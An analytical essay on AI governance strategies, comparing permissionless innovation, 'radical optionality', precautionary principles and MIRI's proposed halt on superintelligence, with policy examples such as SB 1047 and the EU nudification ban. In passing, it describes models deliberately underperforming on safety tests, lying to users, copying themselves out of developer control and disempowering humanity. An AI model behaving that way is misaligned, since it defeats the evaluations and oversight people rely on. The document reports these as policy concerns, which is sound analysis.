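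Thierer's main argument is that people find out what a technology is good for, and what is wrong with it, by trying it. *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation*, a blog post by Richard Jones based on a lecture at University College London, explains the theory behind this view, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued that knowledge of what people need and what might work is scattered across society, and that much of it is tacit, meaning that people can act on it but can't write it down. A central planner therefore could not collect it, whereas entrepreneurs can each back a guess and the market shows which guesses were good. Michael Polanyi, a friend of Hayek's, extended the argument to science, and predicted that central direction of scientists' work would bring progress "virtually to a standstill".

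Jones finds this argument powerful but incomplete. Markets weight people's preferences by how much money they have, so developers neglect the diseases of poor tropical countries and cater to rich people who want to travel in space. He also points out that many twentieth-century inventions came from firms that governments sheltered from competition. Bell Labs developed the transistor and Unix under a telephone monopoly. When governments opened energy markets to competition, spending on energy research collapsed worldwide. A competitive market may therefore fund too little invention, even if it chooses well among inventions.

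### Rules that outlast their reasons

Defenders of free development also distrust rules because legislators and officials rarely remove them when circumstances change. Thierer cites the American taxi commissions that tried to stop the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. Licensing had protected passengers who could not judge a driver or a fare before getting in. Driver ratings and fares quoted in advance solved part of that problem, but the commissions still had their rules, and taxi owners had an interest in keeping them. New firms have few defenders like that, and Thierer quotes the congressman Jim Cooper: "The future has no lobbyists." *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, accepts that legislating on a new technology is sometimes sensible, but argues that the instinct to do so more often goes beyond what is justified.

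Winter and Bullock use the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as an example. Record companies feared that digital tape recorders would let people make endless perfect copies, so Congress required manufacturers of digital audio recorders to pay royalties and build in a control that blocked copies of copies. The Act became mostly obsolete almost immediately, as personal computers spread and people used them to copy music. It did not cover general-purpose computers, and in 1999 a federal appeals court held that it did not cover an early portable MP3 player either.

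The Act is good evidence that legislators can regulate the wrong devices, but weaker evidence that early rules stifle invention, because it failed by not covering the new technology, and companies went on to sell MP3 players freely. A law that covered every device able to copy sound would have lasted longer and might have done far more damage. Winter and Bullock contrast the Act with the American government's hands-off approach to the early internet, which they think holds up better in hindsight.

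### The victims of technology that nobody built

Doctors can identify patients injured by a harmful medicine much more easily than people who die because a regulator delayed a good one, and deaths from delay rarely prompt an inquiry. Thierer therefore wants regulators to count the benefits their restrictions prevent. One of his examples is the genetic testing company 23andMe. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered it to stop marketing health information with its $99 home test, and later allowed it to give customers only limited results.

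Jones's much larger example is the Haber–Bosch process, which takes nitrogen from the air to make fertiliser. The scientist Vaclav Smil estimates that more than half the world's population would starve without it. Yet the process depends on fossil fuels, so people cannot rely on it indefinitely in its present form. Jones concludes that failing to innovate is irresponsible too. But he thinks the right technologies are far from inevitable and will require a serious change of course, so he does not conclude that developers left alone will produce them. On this point he is closer to Stirling than to Thierer.

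The most serious case is nuclear power, where critics argue that excessive regulation made reactors so expensive that countries went on burning coal. Winter and Bullock, who have some sympathy with this view, write that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear power could have prevented. Checking this figure would require estimating how many more reactors utilities would have built under lighter rules, how much coal those reactors would have replaced and how many people that coal killed, then subtracting deaths from any additional accidents.

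It is very hard to estimate how many more reactors would have been built under lighter rules. Reactors have the long lead times, large units and high fixed costs that Collingridge warned about, so they would have been a risky investment anyway. Regulators make these problems worse when they change their requirements during construction. The industry's designs also owed much to military programmes, so it did not grow out of free experiment. The history makes it plausible that overregulation caused many deaths, but not that deregulation alone would have made nuclear power cheap.

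### Muddling through

In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), Thierer objects that the dilemma of control contains a hidden recommendation to control technologies while they are young. He complains that scholars who call for "anticipatory" or "upstream" governance rarely explain what they would do. In his view, technology and society keep adjusting to each other, and people will "muddle through" as they have before.

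This is a poor description of Collingridge, whose remedies were mostly meant to limit the harm from mistakes. He and Thierer have more in common than Thierer suggests. Both distrust forecasts and favour trial and error, and Collingridge followed Lindblom, who wrote the classic defence of muddling through. But Collingridge wanted people to ask before a trial whether they could withstand its failure, whereas Thierer would let the trial go ahead unless someone can make a strong case that it will do serious harm.

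Muddling through works best when someone can undo the harm. Jones describes the British online lender Wonga, which used automated credit checks to make short-term loans. The regulator stepped in only after the company had lent to many people who could not afford to repay, and Wonga agreed to write off £220 million. A lender can cancel a debt, even if that doesn't make up for all the misery the debt has caused, but nobody can recall a released organism or a stolen AI model.

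Thierer's argument also assumes that free developers will try many different things. As Collingridge warned, competition does not guarantee this. AI companies can compete fiercely while training ever larger models of much the same kind. The cost of entry further limits the range of approaches tried. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, reports in *AI Preparedness* that the cost of training frontier models, the most capable ones, has grown 2.4-fold each year since 2016. At that rate, the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, which few of the scattered people whose knowledge Hayek valued can afford.

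Defenders of free development can reasonably reply that officials read the same forecasts as executives, so they may put public money into the same favoured technology. Regulation can also narrow the search for alternatives, because a small firm may not survive a compliance cost that a large one barely notices. And outsiders do sometimes catch up with established firms. The Chinese startup DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1, a state-of-the-art reasoning model that it released in January 2025. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, however, and DeepSeek found a cheaper way to build a familiar kind of system, not a different kind. These arguments show that restrictions may narrow the search, but they don't show that unrestricted developers will explore widely. A government that accepted both points might leave developers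 free and fund neglected approaches itself.

In *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, Dotson (2015) objects on democratic grounds that permissionless innovation is a way of thinking that obstructs public control of technology. Thierer, by contrast, has a chapter called "Saving Progress from the Technocrats". If technocrats are experts who choose for other people without asking them, the word can fit developers as well as regulators.

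### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock share much of Thierer's suspicion of early rules, but they think people who hold his view tacitly assume AI will not become extremely powerful. They compare AI to nuclear weapons rather than nuclear power. However badly governments regulated reactors, hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy warheads. If AI has comparable military uses, governments will intervene whatever libertarians prefer, and they are likely to do it clumsily if they are unprepared. Thierer would presumably make an exception for warheads, as he does for uranium. The disagreement is about whether governments should start preparing before they know an exception is needed.

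The argument for radical optionality has four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that developers will build transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. People are profoundly uncertain about what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, and how society should handle them.
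3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably require some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the systems exist.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth assumption. If a government could recruit experts and set up secure testing in a month, it could safely do nothing until danger appeared.

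The strategy is radical mainly because Winter and Bullock want governments to commit "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" to it. They argue that a 5 per cent chance of improving the most important transition in human history would justify a measure, even with a 95 per cent chance that the money would be wasted. But political capital is scarcer than this suggests, since a legislature that spends a month on one bill has less time for others. The same arithmetic would also justify a conclusion they don't want, that governments should impose a costly restriction on developers if it had a small chance of preventing disaster.

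They avoid that conclusion by counting harm to innovation separately, because they think the benefits of AI may be as vast as the risks. Powerful systems might, for example, prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. This is a serious argument against a long ban, but a weaker one against a short delay, which would usually only postpone those benefits.

### What governments would build

Several of the measures gather information. Reporting rules require companies to send sensitive details to a government agency, while transparency rules require them to publish less sensitive material so that academics and campaigners can examine it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require publication. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety test results and how they protect their models from theft, but the government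 dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock put the burden of reporting at about five companies each sending one email every few months, which leaves out the work of preparing the reports. They would then add independent audits to check whether each company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

Employees may know about a danger that no report mentions. California already protects workers who report violations of the law, and SB 53 also protects those who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage those risks. Winter and Bullock want federal protection for anyone who warns a designated agency about a serious danger, even if the company has broken no law. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities,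 many of them critical. A company that released a similar model without warning would probably have broken no law.

Governments would also test models themselves and support independent evaluators. Winter and Bullock want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, a firm legal basis and more money. Its British counterpart has roughly ten times the funding. Staff are harder to find than money, since Meta has offered AI researchers ten-figure pay packages (Bullock 2026). One proposal is a reserve corps of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. The essay also recommends voluntary security standards for AI laboratories, since a government cannot control the use of a model that a foreign power has already copied.

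All this could improve decisions without fixing them in advance. But it doesn't show how to write a rule for a technology that may change considerably before anyone needs the rule.

### Rules and definitions that can change

Winter and Bullock recommend if-then rules, which take effect only when a stated trigger occurs. For instance, a legislature might require an outside security audit if a model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Developers whose models cannot do this would not have to pay for an audit. Alternatively, regulators could require companies to reduce a risk but let them choose the method.

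Their main example of an inflexible definition is SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek released R1, whose base model apparently cost far less to train. The bill would not have covered this state-of-the-art system, and legislators would have needed many months and a new bill to correct the definition. A regulator with the power to update it could have done so much faster.

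The example shows that training cost is a poor measure of capability. The law might still have worked, because the threshold could have covered the most expensive models, and the harm from missing R1 would have depended on how dangerous R1 was. Winter and Bullock also acknowledge that legislators probably added the cost threshold to reassure startups, after earlier drafts had left more to regulators. A threshold written into law gives small firms more assurance than one an agency can lower the next year.

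The European Union's AI Act is flexible in many places, and it largely lets the European AI Office decide which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk" and so have extra duties. But it is rigid in an important way, because it requires regulators to classify models rather than companies. Developers often modify existing models, and it can be unclear whether the result is a new model with a full set of duties or another version of the old one. The office cannot avoid this problem by classifying companies instead.

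Winter and Bullock conclude that legislatures should leave more of these definitions to agencies. But something has to stay fixed, or the agency's power would have no clear limit. They recognise that unelected officials would gain power over a very important technology, and that the US Supreme Court has recently restricted how much rule-making Congress can delegate. They would limit what each agency may decide and have elected politicians supervise the agencies.

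### Tentative rules and robust policies

Scholars of innovation had a similar idea before the current argument about AI. In *The tentative governance of emerging science and technology*, Kuhlmann, Stegmaier and Konrad (2019) call governance tentative when it is designed to be "prudent and preliminary rather than assertive and persistent", leaving room to probe and learn instead of setting definitive targets. They find that emerging technologies need this approach, though often in combination with firmer rules. Tentative governance can also mean imposing a restriction and expecting to revise it, whereas Winter and Bullock are tentative about whether to restrict AI at all. A licence that expires after two years, for example, would restrict developers from the first day, which radical optionality mostly tries to avoid.

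Provisional rules make investment decisions harder. In *Beyond the limits to governance*, Lyall and Tait (2019) draw on case studies in the life sciences, where innovators press for clarity, consistency and stability. They recommend shifting from tentative to more "adaptive" governance as work moves from early research towards products, and they warn that public engagement may never produce a consensus. This shift is hard to time for AI, because companies release models to the public while still finding out what the models can do.

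The Centre for Future Generations looks for policies that would be useful however AI develops. Its five scenarios are a plateau in progress, domination by a few firms, an arms race between the United States and China, international cooperation after an incident or strong evidence of danger, and a takeoff in which AI systems automate their own improvement. The researchers began with more than forty policy options. Evaluators rated each for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and how well it would work across the scenarios, and chose their personal top ten. The centre kept twenty that did well overall. It considers six especially urgent: a unified European capital market, government AI experts paid close to industry salaries, special zones for computing centres, AI-powered cyber defence, research on making models harder to misuse, and basic safety science.

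Hiring experts fits radical optionality well, but the computing zones commit Europe to building more AI capacity. That capacity would be valuable in an arms race but might also help start one, much as planners in the hedging circle helped create the demand they had forecast. CFG accepts that today's policies affect which futures are possible, yet it rates each policy against five futures that stay the same whatever Europe does. It also advises against picking single measures from the list, because many depend on one another. A government that adopts the whole package is making a large commitment, even if each part looks useful in every scenario.

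### Who decides when to act

Preparation only postpones the decision to restrict AI. Winter and Bullock consider the objection that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that most of their proposals provide information and staff rather than power over developers. But Bullock admits he cannot promise that nobody will abuse new powers, or that everyone will agree on when AI is dangerous enough to regulate. Better information may not produce agreement, because two officials can accept the same test results and still disagree about whether the danger is tolerable. Stirling calls this ambiguity.

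A government might also see the danger and still be unable to act. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, says that controlling a risk takes technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. Radical optionality would provide a good deal of competence and administrative capacity, but much less authority. Winter and Bullock deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list because a government could use them to punish opponents or entrench itself. They cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government appeared to abuse powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies because it disliked the company's position in a contract negotiation.

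Winter and Bullock's caution is reasonable, but if existing powers proved inadequate in a crisis, Congress would have to pass a new law. They point out that only 27 bills became law in 2023.

If-then rules are probably the best answer, because legislators can agree on the trigger and the consequence before they know which company will be affected. Some supporters of AI development want such thresholds soon. In *AI: Why We Can't Stop (but Must Steer)*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Upadhyaya (2026) argues that nobody can stop AI development but governments should steer it while they still have leverage. She proposes that the United States and India jointly define capability levels that would trigger rigorous safety testing, with limits on using such systems in especially sensitive areas. These rules depend on good measurement. A developer that tests its own model has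 a reason to find it just below the threshold, so outside evaluators need enough access to check the result.

### Convenience to industry

Radical optionality would require little of AI companies, which may make critics suspicious. Companies that commented on the proposed federal reporting rule accepted its basic idea, and some leading developers have asked for mandatory audits. Winter and Bullock regard this as an advantage. California and New York have passed transparency laws, whereas a treaty against frontier development has, in their view, no realistic chance in the near future. They therefore advise people who want stricter rules to support these measures in the meantime. This is sound advice unless the mild measures replace stronger ones, which might happen if legislators pass a transparency law and feel they have dealt with AI.

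A policy can suit companies and still be right. The more serious problem is that Winter and Bullock keep only measures that place almost no burden on developers, which excludes any measure that would burden them substantially but be well worth it. A compulsory month of outside testing before each major release might fail their standard even if it prevented a serious accident.

Yet they don't especially trust companies. They argue that private governance, in which the government would license competing private regulators, would still need a capable public office to supervise it. They also note that nobody can force a company to obey a voluntary standard. Bullock considers radical optionality compatible with strict liability and compulsory insurance, which could be expensive for developers. If governments adopted these as well, the strategy would be much less convenient for industry.

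People inside the industry also disagree about how much freedom it should have. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules. His proposal goes further than radical optionality. It does not prove that such rules are wise, since a leading company might gain from rules that hold back its competitors. But it makes it harder to argue that waiting to restrict development is simply what the industry wants.

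### Whether there is time

The strategy fails if dangerous systems arrive before governments are ready. Winter and Bullock worry particularly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, were doing a growing share of its research. Of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for serving models.

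Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI now has what it calls an automated research intern. The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's larger goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Doubling agents' success rate does not necessarily double the speed of research. Suppose two-to-four-hour tasks fill half of a research team's time, and a task takes no human time when an agent succeeds. In March, with a success rate of 23 per cent, agents would have saved 0.5 × 0.23, or about 12 per cent of the team's time, making the team about 1.13 times as fast as it would be without them. In October they would have saved 23 per cent of its time, making it about 1.3 times as fast. The real gain could be smaller, because people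 have to check the work and wait for computing power, or larger if agents also take over longer tasks. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over.

This helps explain why Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's account of the report, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But in late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a significant factor in the laboratory's stronger competitive position, as Faridi (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*. The October report deserves more weight because it drew on measurements, and the head of a laboratory has reasons to sound impressive. However, it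 covered earlier months and may have missed a recent change.

These figures are a problem for Winter and Bullock's case, though none of them shows that AI development has escaped human control or that its overall pace has exploded. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate in seven months, while Winter and Bullock themselves assume that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years. When they published their essay in April 2026, OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher was less than two years away. They could fairly answer that this is a reason to start preparing at once, and they accept that preparation may at some point stop being enough.

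Advocates of early closure also have less time, because treaties and licensing agencies take years to set up too. But an effective halt would slow developers while governments prepared, whereas hiring more officials would not. If Winter and Bullock want to avoid a halt, they should probably put if-then rules ahead of most of their other measures. Legislators could pass these rules before the agencies are fully staffed and rely on outside evaluators at first. If progress stalled before any model triggered the rules, they would burden developers very little.

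## The case for closing dangerous paths early

An if-then rule works only if somebody notices the trigger in time, and advocates of early closure doubt that anyone reliably will where the danger is greatest. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental work) instead of "waiting for another warning shot".

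### The argument from irreversible harm

The argument has three premises:

1. Some technological paths could lead to an outcome that ends all later choice, such as human extinction.
2. People on such a path may get no clear warning before it is too late to leave.
3. A society can reopen a path that it has closed, but it cannot undo an outcome of this kind.

If all three are true, closing the path early preserves more options than leaving it open.

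The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has applied this reasoning to AI in the most detail. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain that an automated training process sets a model's billions or trillions of numerical weights, and developers do not write its goals into it. Nobody can tell from the weights why the model made a particular choice, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. If a model with the wrong goals became capable enough to overpower people, it might kill them to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

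Scher and colleagues think this is likely, but they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt. The evidence for that figure is expert opinion. In a 2023 survey, 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, but that could include disasters that most people would survive. In Stirling's scheme this is uncertainty rather than risk, because people can name the outcome but have no record from which to calculate its probability. The first premise needs only a serious possibility, and these opinions are enough for that. An imaginable route to disaster would not be enough, because people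 can imagine one for almost any technology.

Scher and colleagues support the second premise by pointing out that researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will develop a dangerous capability. Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about sevenfold, which equals roughly two years of ordinary progress. Tests may also miss a dangerous capability because, as MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research notes, a model can deliberately underperform on them.

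But MIRI's researchers also cite many cases of existing models misbehaving, such as by lying to users, and Miotti's phrase implies that at least one warning shot has already happened. People may disagree about what a warning means. Barnett and Scher acknowledge in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that evidence which convinces some people can leave others entirely unmoved. This is awkward for advocates of early closure, because officials who could not agree after a warning are even less likely to agree without one.

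The third premise is the weakest. Research teams disperse during a ban, and lifting it does not help people who died waiting for a treatment. A government could also use its enforcement powers to entrench itself, which might take away most people's choices for a very long time. Extinction would still be worse, since even a very durable regime may eventually fall. The comparison therefore favours closure when catastrophe is reasonably likely and the closure is easy to lift, but the two sides are much closer if either condition fails.

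### What a government can close

Closing "AI" could mean anything from punishing one kind of misuse to stopping a whole direction of research.

| What closes | Example | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A use | Making sexual images of people without their consent | The image model and its other uses |
| A capability | Models that can design a dangerous virus | Models that lack this ability |
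| A line of research | Methods that make it cheaper to train the most capable models | Research on other kinds of AI |
| A whole trajectory | All development towards superintelligence | Existing models and specialised systems |

Banning a use usually restricts a technology the least, because the technology stays available for everything else. But the ban prevents only harm that requires someone to misuse the system, and only if the law can reach that person. Someone who fears that a system might act dangerously on its own has to block at least a capability. Since researchers cannot yet predict which training run will produce a given capability, someone with that fear may want to stop the research or the whole trajectory.

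### The ban on nudification apps

Nudification apps use AI to turn ordinary pictures of people into realistic nude or sexual images. Earlier in 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social media platform X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). In July the European Union amended its AI Act to prohibit such systems, and the ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

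Jarovsky (2026) describes the terms of the ban in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Providers may not sell or launch a system intended to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. They also break the law if their system was built for another purpose but lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material without significant technical modification. Deployers, the Act's term for those who use a system, break the law only if they intend to make such material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

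Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the Parliament's *AI Act* announcement. That description fits the apps but not the technology behind them. Legislators wrote in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or manipulate images. A company can therefore still sell an image model that could produce nude pictures, provided its filters and other safeguards reliably prevent illegal ones. Legislators also left out cartoonish images and medical uses to which the patient consents, and defended the prohibitions as "closely tailored".

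The ban prohibits both a use and the supply of tools without safeguards. It did not come especially early, since many people had already suffered by the time legislators acted, but they were still able to act. Advocates of wider closure think legislators would not get a second chance after a mistake with superintelligence.

Even a narrow ban needs enforcement, and in the week before this one took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it. The law that banned this one use of AI also gave the developers of many others more time by postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the text.

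### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, has also organised a petition with a far broader demand. It launched the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which would stay in force until a broad consensus of scientists expected developers to build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the project.

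*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the best-known signatories, including the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry. The total has since passed 71,000, including 5,000 people who signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō. Opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines, but the signatories may have different reasons for it, since the institute's introduction mentions economic obsolescence, lost liberties and national security as well as extinction.

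The institute also published a poll of Americans, in which 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His claim goes further than the published figures, because someone can reject unregulated development and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

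Under the proposal, nobody could develop superintelligence until its conditions were satisfied, and no institution has the job of deciding when that is. Russell therefore understates it when he calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" because it only requires adequate safety measures. The signatories do not specify how broad the consensus must be, or whether the Chinese public must agree as well as the American one. In its press release the institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks", but in its introduction to the Statement it writes "essentially all". A system might meet the first definition years before the second, so legislators would have to choose between them.

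### Off Switch and Halt

MIRI's strategy, which it calls Off Switch and Halt and restated in 2026, has more machinery. The steps run in this order:

1. Governments build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to find and stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world.
2. A disaster or near-disaster persuades them to use it, or they decide not to wait for one.
3. They deal with any immediate emergency, such as an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's control.
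4. They pause the most advanced development for months or years. The United States might begin alone if it had a large enough lead. Otherwise China would have to pause at the same time.
5. They use the pause to set up a global moratorium, which could last for decades, while specialised systems for work such as medical research continue.

The strategy is meant to avoid four catastrophes. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems disempower humanity, probably killing everyone. The second is misuse, in which malicious or reckless people use AI to cause a disaster, for instance by making biological weapons. The third is a war between great powers over AI, and the fourth is lock-in of a harmful order, such as a stable global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of each under their strategy and three alternatives.

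| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project: the American government races to build superintelligence first | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: governments mostly leave companies alone | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage: rival states deter one another from advancing | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

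The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, given without ranges, so a multicriteria mapping with their opponents might produce a very different table. Even on their ratings, a halt is no better than the light-touch approach at preventing harmful lock-in. Their case depends on the other three columns, especially loss of control.

Unlike the rest, the first step doesn't stop anyone from developing anything. Barnett and Scher recognise that there is too little agreement for a halt, so they mainly call for humanity to "preserve the option to halt". They ask whether an American president who wanted to stop AI development tomorrow could do so, and under which legal powers. Someone who thinks a halt would be foolish today can still want to know the answer. Winter and Bullock similarly want governments to prepare for interventions they may never make.

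Existing tools are far more modest. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets a business cut off the credentials of a single AI agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. This could stop an agent that was deleting files, but not a laboratory training a new model. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would not run without a valid operating licence, which would be closer to an off switch.

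Building such a system, however, makes a halt easier and therefore more likely, and it gives somebody the power to order one. Barnett and Scher themselves ask who should hold that power, how to keep it from people who want to seize power more broadly, and how many costly false alarms to accept in exchange for acting in time.

### A treaty for the halt

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement for the halt, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition. The coalition would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and would have to approve and monitor those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. To let inspectors check compliance, anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

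A limit on scale would not hold for long on its own, because better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. On past trends, the amount needed falls to a third each year, so in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations would match today's run of 10²⁴, without anyone's approval. The draft therefore also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

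They would extend the restrictions to other AI approaches that seemed likely to produce superintelligence, since these might need far less computation. Yet Barnett and Scher list AI approaches with "better safety properties" among the alternatives that humanity might explore during a moratorium. Somebody would have to judge which approaches are safer before anyone has developed them far enough to know, so closing one trajectory leaves the dilemma of control in place for the others.

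### Three versions of precaution

These proposals are versions of an older idea, the precautionary principle. In the classic form that Stirling gives, governments should not delay action to prevent serious harm to people or nature just because the science is unsettled. People derive very different rules from it for cases such as a company wanting to train a model ten times larger than any before when independent evaluators cannot tell whether it will be dangerous.

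Under the strictest version, the company must prove the model safe before training it. Nobody can prove this about a model that does not exist, so training never begins. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that such a rule, applied consistently, would forbid every course of action, because refusing a technology can also do harm. A regulator who had to prove that rejecting nuclear power was safe would have to account for deaths from coal.

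A second version weighs the benefits of precaution against its drawbacks. The 1992 Rio Declaration, the best-known statement of the principle, doesn't require proof of danger before acting, but it calls only for "cost-effective" measures. The regulator might let the company train the model in stages, with outside tests after each. This version is much more practical, but it requires at least a rough estimate of the harm, and precaution was supposed to help people who have no good estimate.

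The third version reserves strict treatment for outcomes that are both vast and irreversible. Scher and colleagues take this view. They accept that bans are usually the wrong response to a dangerous technology but consider superintelligence a unique case. The regulator would stop the training run if extinction was a credible result, so much depends on what counts as credible. She would also have to consider catastrophes that the model might prevent, such as a pandemic. The Statement on Superintelligence combines this version with the strictest one, because its signatories demand something close to proof of safety, but only for superintelligence.

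Stirling rejects the charge that precaution is hostile to innovation. He treats it mainly as a better way of examining a technology. He thinks regulators should ask what the alternatives are, and whether anyone has looked hard enough for harm to be confident that there is none. When several paths seem about equally good on balance, they should prefer the most reversible. Precaution doesn't automatically require a ban, and it can help neglected technologies. Stirling credits Denmark's anti-nuclear movements of the 1970s with driving alternative energy strategies there, and suggests that the modern wind industry might never have become competitive without those strategies.

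Critics such as Thierer focus instead on the developer who has to wait. If permission takes years, the developer's path is closed, however thorough the regulator's review. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Stirling is talking mostly about appraisal and his critics mostly about commitment. Precaution widens what regulators consider, but it often leads them to hold back the product they are assessing. That opens another path only if someone is ready to develop one, as people in Denmark were.

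Stirling's preference for reversible paths supports MIRI only in part. Building a superintelligence might be the least reversible thing anyone could do. But a worldwide inspection system would be large, centralised and slow to dismantle, much like the projects Collingridge distrusted.

### Less careful developers

A country that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Scher and colleagues largely agree. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They reply that the halt must cover every country, and that the United States and China could bring in the others with security guarantees, access to computing and, if necessary, sanctions. This reply answers the objection only if the halt is global.

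The reply also depends on political will that Scher and colleagues said did not exist in 2025. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as arms control treaties often have. In September 2026 world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence, which is still far short of agreeing to let foreign inspectors into data centres. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but wrote that the urgency "requires practical solutions".

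If sanctions failed, coalition members could disrupt a rogue project. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high when states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, but low under a halt. This difference is plausible if the great powers have agreed in advance what counts as a violation and the offender is a small state, but much less so if the offender is China or the United States.

### The power to enforce

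Enforcement would require governments to track chips, monitor training runs and watch researchers, and an authoritarian government would find these powers useful. The American and Chinese governments would also be the first members of the council that controls the agreement. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative concentrates power even more, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence might gain unrivalled economic and military strength. They estimate that between one and ten people would control it.

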